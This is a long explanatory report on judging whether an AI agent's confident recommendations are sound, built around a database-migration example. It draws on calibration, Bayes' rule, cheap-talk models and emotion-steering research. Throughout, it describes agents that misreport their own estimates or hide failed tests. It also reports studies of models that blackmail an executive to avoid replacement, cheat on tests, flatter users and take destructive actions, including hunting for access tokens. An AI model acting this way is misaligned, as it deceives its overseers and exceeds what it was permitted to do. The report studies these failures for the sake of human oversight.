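# Telling an AI system's overconfident advocacy from sound reasoning

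## What the judge has to tell apart

When an AI system recommends a course of action, it usually gives reasons and some indication of how sure it is. Overconfident advocacy is a recommendation made with more certainty than the evidence supports. It is hard to tell from sound reasoning because both can be fluent and orderly, and because the person reading the case often knows less about the matter than the system does. Psychologists have studied how people respond to confident advice, economists have modelled what an interested party's argument is worth, and computer scientists have tested whether AI systems' stated confidence matches their accuracy. In this report, the advocate is the AI system that argues for a plan, and the judge is the person or second AI system that must decide whether the advocate's case is sound.

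### A weekend migration

Even slight overconfidence can do damage, as an invented example shows. A company keeps its customer records in an old database. Its AI engineering agent urges it to move them to a new database this weekend, without keeping the old one ready to take over if the move fails. The agent puts the chance of success at 95%. If the move succeeds, the company saves $400,000. If it fails, the company loses $6 million. The head of operations, who is the judge here, has to answer by Friday.

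A 95% chance sounds like ample assurance. Whether it is depends on the payoffs. Let *p* be the probability of success, count in millions of dollars, and set the value of doing nothing at zero. The expected value of the plan, meaning the average result over many gambles of this sort, is then

EV = 0.4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 6.4*p* − 6.

The plan is worth the same as doing nothing when 6.4*p* = 6, or *p* = 93.75%. This is the break-even probability: the plan is worth more than doing nothing only if its chance of success is higher than this. For any plan with a gain G and a loss L, the break-even probability is L/(G + L), so it approaches 100% as the loss grows relative to the gain. It is high here because the loss is fifteen times the gain.

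At the agent's 95%, the expected value is 6.08 − 6 = 0.08, a gain of $80,000, so the company should accept the plan. At 90%, it is 5.76 − 6 = −0.24, a loss of $240,000, so the company should refuse. Each percentage point is worth $64,000, and the plan breaks even at 93.75%, only 1.25 points below the agent's figure. If plans like this one really succeed 93 times in 100, an agent that says 95% overstates the chance by just two points, and the company that follows it loses $48,000 on average.

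The margin looks even thinner when expressed as failure rates. The agent claims the move would fail one time in 20, and the company can tolerate one failure in 16. It seems unlikely that anyone could tell those two rates apart by reading a memo, however carefully.

This arithmetic rests on two assumptions. The first is that every dollar matters equally, but a company that a $6 million loss would bankrupt should require a chance of success higher than 93.75%. The second is that the old database can stay in service at no cost. If it can't, doing nothing also costs money, and the required chance is lower.

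### Argument, conclusion, decision

If the move goes well, people at the company will say on Monday that the agent was right. They may mean that it argued well, that the records arrived safely, or that going ahead was wise, and one of these can be true when another is false.

In logic, a sound argument has true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, so the conclusion must be true. Forecasts can't meet that standard, but a forecast can be sound in a looser sense if the evidence is accurate, the advocate has not left out anything that would change the assessment, and the evidence supports the conclusion as strongly as the advocate says it does.

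Suppose the agent had claimed only that the migration would probably work, and had shown good evidence for a 90% chance. The company goes ahead and the migration works. The argument was sound and its conclusion was true, but the decision was still bad because the company took a gamble with an expected loss of $240,000 and happened to win.

A sound argument and a good decision can still end in a loss. If good evidence supports a 97% chance of success, the plan is worth $208,000 on average, and a manager who approves it decides well. But three in 100 such migrations will fail, and each failure loses $6 million. An agent can also argue badly for a plan that deserves approval, for instance by citing only the database vendor's sales brochure when the true chance is 97%. Approving the plan would then be profitable on average, though the judge couldn't have known that from the memo.

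So Monday's result is weak evidence about the quality of the case. A migration with a 90% chance of success will succeed nine times in ten, and each success will seem to vindicate the agent that said 95%. A fairer test is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted things happen. If a well-calibrated advocate rates a hundred plans at 95%, about 95 of them succeed. If only 90 do, the advocate is overconfident at that level. Forecasters have scores for measuring calibration, but these require many forecasts, and a company moving its customer database for the first time may not have them.

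### Who the advocate is

The advocate in these cases is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, read files and carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one.

Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In the example, the agent's chain of thought might estimate how long the copying will take, list things that could go wrong, and weigh one against the other. The memo to the head of operations is a separate text. The chain of thought may show how the model arrived at 95%, or it may be a poor guide to that, and the judge does not always get to see it.

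People increasingly get recommendations from AI agents at work. At Anthropic, which develops Claude, Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Leads" is a level on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, and it means that a person gives a broad instruction and oversees the work, while the AI system can do most of it. Anthropic found no work at the next level up, where the system operates without a human in the loop.

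The figure is one company's rating of itself, and an AI developer is presumably well ahead of most firms. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports Anthropic's own reservations: developers have no standard method for such measurements, and relying on AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. On supervision, however, Anthropic's account has outside support. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR, an independent research organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and concluded in November 2026 that human researchers remain in control. A person who supervises this work is in the judge's position. The agent has done most of the task, knows its details better, and writes the case for the next step, which the supervisor can approve or refuse.

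### Four histories behind one memo

Suppose four companies receive identical memos from their AI agents. Each memo describes successful rehearsals and a well-prepared team, and gives a 95% chance of success. The companies differ only in how their agents came to write the memo.

At one company, the agent reasoned soundly. It rehearsed the move on a full copy of the data, reviewed records of comparable migrations, looked for ways the plan could fail, and based its 95% figure on what it found. The figure is informative because the agent would have given a lower one, or advised against the move, if the rehearsals had gone badly.

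The agent at the next company was honest but overconfident. It did similar work and had no stake in the answer, but it never discovered that a billing program reads from the old database every night. Its 95% estimate accounted for the problems it thought of and barely allowed for any it missed. If somebody told it about the billing program, it would lower its estimate.

In another case, the agent was told to finish the migration this quarter, settled on this weekend, and only then assembled its reasons. It looked for faults only in the rehearsals that failed, and it left those runs out of the memo. This is motivated reasoning, in which a wanted or predetermined conclusion steers the reasoning. Every sentence in the memo can be true, because the distortion lies in which results the agent examined and which it let pass. If someone told this agent about the billing program, it would probably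 explain why the program does not matter. The explanation might even be correct, which is partly why the case is hard to recognise from a single exchange.

The agent at the last company was deliberately deceptive. In its own working it estimated the chance at 80%, but it wrote 95% because a figure below the break-even would have stopped the project.

Words such as "honest", "motivated" and "deliberate" usually describe people, but they can be applied to a language model without settling whether it has beliefs or wishes. A model's reasoning is motivated if it would treat the same evidence differently had it started from a different conclusion. A statement is deceptive if it departs from the estimate that the model's own processing supports, in a direction that serves some end by misleading the reader. Training can push a model towards any of the three faults, and researchers have begun to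 measure how this happens.

The judge needs to know which fault is present because each calls for a different way of estimating the true chance from what the agent supplies. If the judge already knew the true chance was 90%, the fault wouldn't affect Friday's decision. The plan would lose $240,000 on average whether the agent was careless, partisan or lying, and the answer should be no. If the agent is honestly overconfident by a steady amount, a judge who knows that its 95% usually means 90% can read it as 90%. A fixed correction like this is less safe with motivated reasoning, because the missing evidence may be trivial in one memo and decisive in the next, so the judge needs to ask what the agent left out. A deceptive agent may choose its answers to those questions with the judge's reaction in mind, so only evidence it doesn't control is of much use.

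Real cases will not fit neatly into these four categories. Motivated reasoning often leads to overconfidence, and an agent that keeps setting aside failed rehearsals is at some point deceiving its reader. A faulty process can also produce a good plan. The agent that settled on this weekend in advance may have chosen a migration with a 97% chance of success, in which case the company would do well to follow the advice despite having good reason to distrust it.

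### Manic advocacy

The four agents wrote identical memos, but agents also differ in manner. Suppose nothing new comes to light between Monday and Thursday. On Monday the agent lists the weekend move as one option among several. By Wednesday it calls the move the obvious choice and adds that it has handled much harder jobs. On Thursday it sends longer messages, without waiting for replies to the previous ones. It dismisses the fallback as wasted effort and urges the company to commit that night.

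Manic advocacy is advocacy that grows more enthusiastic and certain, presses for speed and discounts risk. The term borrows from psychiatry. *Silence as epistemic agency in mania* sets out the symptoms of a manic episode in the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. They include inflated self-esteem or grandiosity, pressure to keep talking, and excessive involvement in "activities that have a high potential for painful consequences". The World Health Organization's ICD-11 has a closely similar list, which includes "pressured speech" and "impulsive reckless behaviour", according to *Bipolar disorders in ICD-11*. The agent's boast about harder jobs, its run of unanswered messages and its contempt for the fallback match these signs fairly well.

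The rest of the diagnosis has no such counterpart. A manic episode requires a distinct period of abnormally elevated, expansive or irritable mood, together with increased activity or energy, that lasts at least a week or leads to hospitalisation. It must also involve at least three of seven symptoms, including a decreased need for sleep. Hypomania, the milder form, can qualify after four days and does not significantly undermine a person's work or social life. Earlier editions of both manuals required only the change in mood as the entry condition, while the current ones also require the change in activity or energy. A reader of the agent's messages can't observe mood or sleep, so "manic" describes only the text.

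The comparison therefore does not imply that the AI system is ill, that it feels elated, or that the pattern's causes in a model resemble the causes of mania in a person. Nor is it a judgment about people with bipolar disorder. *Silence as epistemic agency in mania* observes that several symptoms of mania could impair epistemic agency, roughly a person's capacity to form and manage beliefs well, and that delusions of grandeur involve false beliefs. But this applies to some symptoms in some people, and is no reason to assume that a statement is false because the speaker was excited.

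Clinicians look for a distinct period in which a person departs from how they normally are, and this part of the clinical definition is useful for judging an AI system too. A judge can compare Thursday's messages with Monday's, and with what the same agent writes about routine jobs. If the agent uses exclamation marks about every task, the judge learns little from seeing them here. The judge learns more if the agent grew more certain over four days without new evidence, because something other than evidence must have raised its confidence.

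Even then, the judge cannot tell from an agent's manner which of the four histories lies behind it. An agent with an excellent plan may press for speed because support for the old database really ends on Sunday. An honest but overconfident agent may sound excited or dry. A deceptive agent has an incentive to sound measured, and may calmly concede a few small risks so that its 95% figure looks careful. Enthusiasm and haste are evidence against a plan only to the extent that they accompany bad plans more often than good ones.

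## How overconfident and manic advocacy arises in language models

A language model can develop a tendency to claim too much during pretraining, when it learns to predict text, or during post-training, when developers reward some answers over others. The conversation in which it gives advice can also lead it to claim too much, as can patterns of internal activity that resemble emotions, according to recent experiments. The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others, and hardly any of it comes from a model arguing for its own plan.

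### What training rewards

Language models may become overconfident in the first stage of training, when they learn to predict what people write. People overrate their own answers, and models may pick up the habit from their writing. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) suggest this explanation after finding that five models overestimated their chances of being right on reasoning problems by 20% to 60%. They showed that models share this human fault, but confirming that it comes from the training text would require changing that text and checking whether the overconfidence goes away.

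Post-training can add to the problem. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores higher. Raters often have to choose without seeing what would come of following either answer.

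Suppose raters compare two memos about the weekend migration. The memos differ only in that one claims a 95% chance of success and the other 90%, and raters pick the surer one 60% of the time. A standard reward model sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B)),

where *r* is the reward for each answer. To match the raters, it has to give the surer memo a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher. Training would then favour the surer memo whether such migrations succeed 95 times in 100 or only 80.

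The 60% is invented, but there is evidence that approval distorts what models write. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (Shin, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that human feedback biases models towards agreeing with users. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 because the model had become too agreeable, and that Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2026 that training a model to be warm made it agree more with false beliefs, especially when users expressed emotion. These findings concern agreement with the user. An agent that presses its own plan on a reluctant manager is doing something different, although it may be agreeing with the person who set the quarterly deadline.

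Scoring can reward overclaiming too. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model can reliably answer 70 of 100 questions and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 30, and 76 on average if it guesses. A developer who uses this score to choose between versions of a model will pick the one that guesses, even though it gives 24 wrong answers on average.

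A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *k*/(1 + *k*). This is the break-even formula from the migration. With no penalty, the break-even is zero, so any answer is better than none. To match the migration, where the loss is fifteen times the gain, a wrong answer would have to lose 15 points. A model that did well on tests with a break-even of zero may therefore be used on plans with a break-even of 93.75%.

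The arithmetic shows the direction of the incentive but not its strength. It also concerns whether a model answers at all, and a model could guess every time while accurately labelling its guesses as 20% likely to be right. This kind of scoring therefore explains assertive answers better than it explains an inflated claim of 95% confidence.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's report on how it tested the model, gives more direct evidence on training. Its researchers took records of sessions in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each one off just before the bad action, and let both the pretrained and the post-trained model continue. The post-trained model was more likely to cheat on tasks and to be overeager, which roughly means taking more initiative than the user wanted, but modestly less likely to deceive or to take destructive actions. In some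 cases, the researchers traced the behaviour to training examples that had reinforced something very similar.

The comparison is imperfect because the pretrained model continued text that the post-trained one had begun. Still, it suggests that post-training made this model bolder in some respects and more careful in others.

Training does not always lead to overconfidence, either. FutureSearch audited forecasts by an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that the agent gave some probabilities that were too cautious for its own analysis. When asked whether the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution by 31 December without an American veto, the agent identified the right route and the right precedent but put the chance at 8%. The resolution passed on 17 November. One such result proves little, since events with an 8% chance do happen, but the mismatch between the analysis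 and the number suggests that the agent was underconfident. Lowering every AI forecast by a fixed amount would have made this one less accurate.

### Agreement between user and model

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs and plans, whatever their merits, sycophancy. In a long conversation, the model's encouragement could make a user who is already keen on a plan even keener, which could in turn lead the model to encourage them more.

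Shin and colleagues tested the first half of this loop with three scenarios in which an office worker wants to quit a job on weak evidence. One wants to become a full-time writer and has about 500 followers, earns $75 a month from writing, and has six months' savings. Another wants to borrow money to expand a three-month-old online shop that has had one profitable month. The third wants to emigrate without a concrete plan. In each scenario, the user claims to be sure, asks the model to agree, and then pushes back with "just tell me it'll be fine".

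The facts stayed the same while the delivery varied. In the "cold" version, the user gave all the facts in one message. In the "neutral" version, the user spread them over several messages without emotion. In the "distress" version, the user again spread them out but also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. If conversation length were the cause, the neutral version should draw more encouragement than the cold one, and if emotion were the cause, the distress version should draw more than the neutral one.

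The team ran each version of each scenario six times on six commercial models, which made 324 conversations. Another model rated the replies on four kinds of encouragement and four kinds of caution, and combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 100, where 50 means as much encouragement as caution. The average was 12.2 for the cold version, 18.6 for the neutral version and 31.5 for the distress version. The rise of 12.9 points with emotion was statistically significant, while the 6.4 points from a longer conversation were not. The models differed a good deal:

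| Model | Neutral | Distress | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | No |

Price did not predict which models would resist. In one reply, Claude Opus 4.8 declined to reassure the user and asked whether the conviction came from wanting to go somewhere or to get away.

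The differences between versions are more reliable than the scores themselves. An average of 31.5 suggests advice that still leans towards caution. But two authors scored a sample of 72 replies by hand, without knowing the version or the model, and their scores were about 24 points higher, which would be enough to put the distress average on the encouraging side. By contrast, a second rating model, from a different company, found nearly the same effect of emotion, 13.9 points. The results for the two Gemini models are the least certain, with only 18 conversations behind each figure in the table.

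In the migration example, a head of operations who tells the agent that the old database is wearing everyone down may therefore get a warmer endorsement of the move, even though nothing about the move has changed. The second half of the loop remains untested, because the users followed a script and couldn't become keener. The users also expressed distress rather than the excitement of manic advocacy, and the plan was always theirs. In a long conversation, an agent also reads its own earlier messages, so its enthusiastic messages from Monday are part of the input when it writes more on Thursday. This design can't test whether they have an effect like that of the user's distress.

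### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations at each step. Researchers can often find a direction in these numbers, called a vector, that corresponds to a particular concept. In a technique called steering, they add the vector to the activations while the model runs and observe what changes. This lets them test cause and effect, which they can't do by reading the model's output alone.

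Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such vectors in Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They began with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. That comes to about 205,000 stories. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations for each emotion, starting from the 50th token (a token is a word or part of a word), by which point the emotion should be apparent. If *m*(e) is the average for one emotion and *m* is the average across all of them, the vector is

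*v*(e) = *m*(e) − *m*.

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral text. To steer the model, they added *αv*(e) to an activation *h*, where *α* sets the strength.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, and only the dose varied. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

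The experiment closest to advocacy measured the model's preferences. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity with a 212-point lead would be chosen over its rival about 77% of the time. The activities themselves hadn't changed, so the shift had no basis in their merits. An agent that rated the weekend move more highly for a similar reason would be a poor guide to it. But the experiment measured only what the model chose, and a model could prefer a plan without believing it will work.

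Steering also changed how the model behaved under pressure. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant and learns that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Weakening "nervous" also raised it, which may hint at how an agent that discounts risk would behave. The released model rarely does this.

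The researchers found the same pattern in programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating, and strengthening "calm" reduced it. Weakening "calm" increased cheating as much as strengthening "desperate" did, and it filled the text with capital letters and outbursts. But when "desperate" was strengthened, the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. An internal state can therefore change what a model does without changing its tone, so a judge who checks only for an excited tone would miss the effect.

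These vectors, however, mostly follow the emotion that matters for the text at hand. Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign of a lasting emotional state in the model's activity, though they note that the model can look back at earlier parts of a conversation. A manic episode, by contrast, lasts for days. If an agent's messages grow more excited between Monday and Thursday, the cause need not be a single state that persisted and intensified.

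### Positive states and destructive actions in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview complicates the impression, left by the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that calm is safe. It covers destructive actions, which are hard-to-reverse operations that the model carried out without proper authorisation or against an explicit instruction. Examples include deleting files that the user never mentioned, overwriting another programmer's work, and, in a case uncomfortably similar to the migration, changing a live database when the user had asked only for a diagnosis.

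The researchers collected real cases from the company's own use of the model, cut each record off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue from there many times. When the model reasoned before acting, it was less likely to do damage, apparently because reasoning made the risks more prominent. When they repeated the test with steering, vectors for positive states such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model reason less often and act destructively more often. Vectors for negative states such as frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect, as did vectors for traits such as "cautious", "analytical" and "perfectionist".

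Unsteered sessions showed a matching pattern. On average, positive emotion vectors were more active just before a destructive action than before a pause for thought in otherwise similar sessions, while negative and cautious ones were less active. The two kinds of evidence are more convincing together, because a steering effect alone might be an artefact of altering the model, and a correlation alone might reflect differences between the tasks.

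Anthropic calls the effect of positive emotion somewhat unexpected. It tentatively explains the effect by analogy with people, who tend to ruminate and feel less able to act in a bad mood. On this account, positive vectors push the model to act immediately, and negative vectors push it to stop and think. The experiments used earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic believes that such actions are much rarer and milder in the final version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that the newer model also sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals.

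"Calm" reduced blackmail and cheating in one model, while "peaceful" increased destructive actions in another. The faults differed as well as the models. In the blackmail and programming tests, pressure from a threat or an impossible task drove the misconduct, whereas many of the destructive actions seem to have come from failing to pause. Calm could plausibly relieve the pressure in the first case and remove a reason to pause in the second. If so, no single emotional state identifies bad advice, and the judge needs to know what kind of mistake the situation makes likely.

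In one case from the system card, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model lacked the credentials to sign and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for access tokens and finally tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. The researchers tracked the model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates them into many narrower patterns called features. Features for security risk were active during the search, so the model represented the danger in some form. A feature for persisting after failure was also active, and one that responds to phrases like "jackpot" grew stronger as the search made progress. Anthropic speculates that the drive to achieve the user's goal outweighed the model's assessment of the risk.

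That is about as close as this research comes to showing growing excitement about a risky course of action, but it is only one episode, and the feature names are the researchers' interpretations of what activates them. Amplifying these features can also have surprising effects. Strongly amplifying the feature for risky code made the model stop and refuse to continue, while in some other settings a moderate increase in such features made misconduct more likely.

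### Mixed results in smaller models

Steering a model requires access to its activations, so outside researchers can't steer Anthropic's models. They can steer small models that anyone can download and run, and some of their results agree with the Mythos Preview findings. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues, mainly at Beihang University, built an agent on Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. They steered it along three scales that psychologists use for emotion: valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much control it involves). Each scale ran from −10 to +10, with 0 as neutral.

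The agent revised its plans 23.2% less often at a valence of +6 than at neutral, and 46.0% less often at an arousal of +3. On a separate safety test, the underlying model's risk of unsafe output fell by 52.7% at a valence of −3, which fits the idea that unpleasant states make a model more careful. But an arousal of +3 also raised the agent's overall success rate by 16.7%, so it may have revised its plans less often because its first plans were better, not because it was ignoring problems. Effects also changed direction along the scales, so a small increase in arousal could help where a large increase did harm.

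A broader study gives reason for caution about steering. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered 23 small models with vectors for six emotions while the models played strategic games such as auctions and bargaining. They measured how far each choice moved as a share of the possible range, then repeated the test with random vectors. In Llama-3.2-1B, emotion vectors and random vectors both moved choices by about 35% of the range on average.

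The emotional content did have some influence on the direction of the shift. In the same model, the average shift towards what human studies would predict was about 4% of the range with emotion vectors and roughly zero with random ones. In other models even this small effect was absent, and in a bidding game where players tend to keep spending to recover what they have already spent, several models shifted slightly away from the prediction. Much of what looks like an emotional effect in these models may therefore come from disturbing them in any way, whatever the emotional content. This objection is weaker against the Mythos Preview result, because a general disturbance would not easily explain why positive and negative vectors had opposite effects, or why unsteered sessions showed the same pattern.

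Researchers can also induce emotion through the prompt. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) offered Qwen3-4B choices between a sure payment and a gamble, such as a certain $5 or a 10% chance of $100. With no emotion in the prompt and a chance to reason first, the model nearly always took the option with the higher expected value. When the prompt told it to be afraid, it almost never gambled. When the prompt told it to be angry, it gambled more, even when the sure payment was worth more on average. A company would make the same error if it approved the migration at a 90% chance of success. Steering the model's activations had smaller and less reliable effects than prompting.

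Subtler prompts may have less effect. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had small models imagine an emotional scene, without naming the emotion, and then play a card game in which the decks with the larger immediate gains lose money in the long run. On average, emotion had no significant effect. For some combinations of model and agent design, anger made the agent less sensitive to penalties or quicker to settle on a few decks. Together with the gambling results, this suggests that a prompt like "you are angry" changes behavior partly because the model is following an instruction to act angry.

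The studies also disagree about whether reasoning helps. In Claude Mythos Preview, pausing to reason reduced destructive actions. But 18 of the 23 small models that Lin and colleagues tested shifted their choices more under steering when they wrote out a chain of thought. Tak and colleagues found that reasoning brought the model's choices closer to expected value but also made the model more sensitive to an induced emotion, which it could then rationalise. A long chain of thought gives a model more chances to notice a risk or to build on a bias that was there at the start.

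### The missing test of excitement

None of these experiments shows that a language model feels anything. Anthropic says so explicitly, and uses the term "functional emotions" for patterns that influence behaviour in some of the ways emotions do. The experiments don't show mania either. "Peaceful" and "relaxed" are pleasant and low in intensity, whereas manic advocacy is energetic and insistent. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors differ mainly in pleasantness and intensity, with "enthusiastic" near the intense end. We therefore can't assume that a result for "peaceful" also holds for "enthusiastic", although both are positive.

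There is also some evidence that training can reduce excitement. Post-training made the "enthusiastic" vector less active in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and made the "reflective", "broody" and "gloomy" vectors more active. Other developers' training may have different effects, and so may prompting a model to be energetic and fast.

No published study seems to have directly measured manic advocacy for a plan. The nearest ones measure whether a model endorses a user's plan, which activities it prefers, how often it revises its own plan, or whether it acts without permission. A direct test could give an agent evidence about a migration and have it write to a manager over several days, with no new facts. Researchers would record its stated chance of success, its demands for speed and the risks it mentions, then repeat the test while steering the model towards excitement, towards calm and along random vectors.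 They would also need plans with known outcomes to check whether a final estimate of 95% is too high.

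## How much a persuasive argument should count

Suppose the head of operations finds the agent's memo about the weekend migration convincing but can't check most of it before Friday. The memo's persuasiveness is itself evidence. How much it should count depends on how often such memos convince the head of operations when the plan would work, and how often they do so when it would fail.

### Being convinced as evidence

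Bayes' rule is the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is simplest when written in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × P(evidence if true)/P(evidence if false).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 3 triples the odds, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged, however impressive the evidence seems.

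Suppose that 70% of comparable migrations succeed. This base rate gives odds of 7 to 3 that the plan will work, before the judge has read anything. Suppose also that one draft of the agent's argument would convince the judge with probability 0.6 if the plan would work and 0.2 if it would fail. If the draft convinces the judge, the likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 7 to 1, a probability of 87.5%.

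Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such migrations, 700 would work, and the agent would convince the judge in 420 of them. The other 300 would fail, and the agent would convince the judge in 60. So 420 of the 480 convincing memos, or 87.5%, argue for plans that would work.

A memo that leaves the judge unconvinced is evidence too. Its likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.8, or one half, so it lowers the probability to 53.8%. The two possible updated probabilities, weighted by how often each occurs, average to the original 70%. A judge who expects to become more confident whatever the memo contains is therefore making a mistake.

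The calculation does not depend on how sure the judge feels. A judge who starts at 70% might finish the memo feeling 99% sure, but if bad plans produce that feeling a third as often as good ones, the probability should rise only to 87.5%. That is still below the migration's break-even probability of 93.75%. Reaching break-even from 70% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.4. Two convincing arguments with a ratio of 3 each would raise the probability to 95.5%, but only if they are independent, and two memos that the same agent wrote from the same rehearsals are hardly independent.

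### The best of ten drafts

A language model can write ten drafts in minutes, and a second model can stand in for the judge and pick the most convincing one. Suppose each draft has the same chances of convincing the judge as before, independently of the others, and the agent always finds a convincing draft if there is one. The probability that it has at least one to show is

1 − 0.4^10 ≈ 0.9999 if the plan would work, and

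1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.893 if it would fail.

The likelihood ratio is now only 1.12, so the judge's belief should rise from 70% to 72.3%, even if the memo is identical to the one that justified 87.5% when the agent wrote a single draft.

| Drafts tried | Convinces if plan would work | Convinces if plan would fail | Likelihood ratio | Justified belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 3.00 | 87.5% |
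| 2 | 0.840 | 0.360 | 2.33 | 84.5% |
| 5 | 0.990 | 0.672 | 1.47 | 77.5% |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.893 | 1.12 | 72.3% |
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.01 | 70.2% |

A judge who doesn't know about the other nine drafts will be about 15 percentage points too confident. Each point is worth $64,000, so the judge will overestimate the plan's expected value by about $970,000.

Greater skill, like more drafts, can make persuasion weaker evidence. If an advocate convinces the judge 95% of the time when the plan would work and 90% of the time when it would fail, the likelihood ratio is only 1.06. If the two rates were equal, the judge's being convinced would be no evidence at all. Skill makes persuasion more informative only when it helps the case for true claims more than the case for false ones. Researchers have begun to measure this difference, called the truth advantage, for AI systems.

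The ten-draft figure is close to a worst case for ten drafts. Drafts by the same model tend to resemble each other, and if the ten would either all succeed or all fail, trying ten is the same as trying one and the ratio stays at 3. The agent may also be bad at predicting which draft will convince.

Training on raters' preferences may already have selected partly for persuasiveness, so even an agent's first draft may persuade for reasons that have little to do with the plan. None of this requires an intention to mislead. If an honest agent writes ten drafts and shows only the clearest, the draft's persuasiveness becomes weaker evidence for the plan, just as much as if a deceptive agent had chosen it.

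### Claims that cost nothing to make

That calculation left out the agent's interests. Economists have studied what a listener can learn when the speaker wants a particular decision and both sides know it. They call a message cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing to send it and the listener can't verify it. The agent's 95% is cheap talk if nothing in the memo lets the judge test it.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a better-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects them both. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth lies in.

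A version of the migration example shows why the company can't rely on precise figures from the agent. Suppose the agent knows the true chance of success, which is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 100%, so the average is still 70%. The company needs a chance of at least 93.75%. The agent's training rewarded finished projects and penalised failures only lightly, so it favours any plan with a chance above 90%.

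If the company believed every figure, an agent that knew the chance was 91% would write 95%. A company that understands this will read "95%" as anywhere between 90% and 100%. The average of that range is 95%, so the company should still approve the plan, but it can't tell a 91% plan from a 99% one.

Now suppose the agent favours any plan above 80%. The same message then means "somewhere between 80% and 100%", which averages 90%, so the company should refuse. Better wording can't help an agent with an excellent plan, because an agent with a mediocre plan could use the same words.

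Crawford and Sobel also found that, under some further assumptions, the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more alike. That matches the example, where moving the agent's threshold from 80% to 90% made its advice usable. But the judge seldom knows where an AI agent's threshold lies, or whether the agent has a stable one.

### Facts the advocate can hide but not falsify

An advocate can convey more when it has evidence that the judge can verify. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and whose commission rises with how much the buyer purchases. The salesman can conceal data but can't misreport it. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Milgrom notes that Sanford Grossman had given essentially the same argument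 in 1980.

Suppose the agent has run ten rehearsals and can't fake the logs. If it reports that at least seven succeeded, the judge should assume exactly seven, because an agent with eight, nine or ten successes would have reported the higher number. An agent with more than seven successes therefore has to report the exact number, or the judge will underestimate it.

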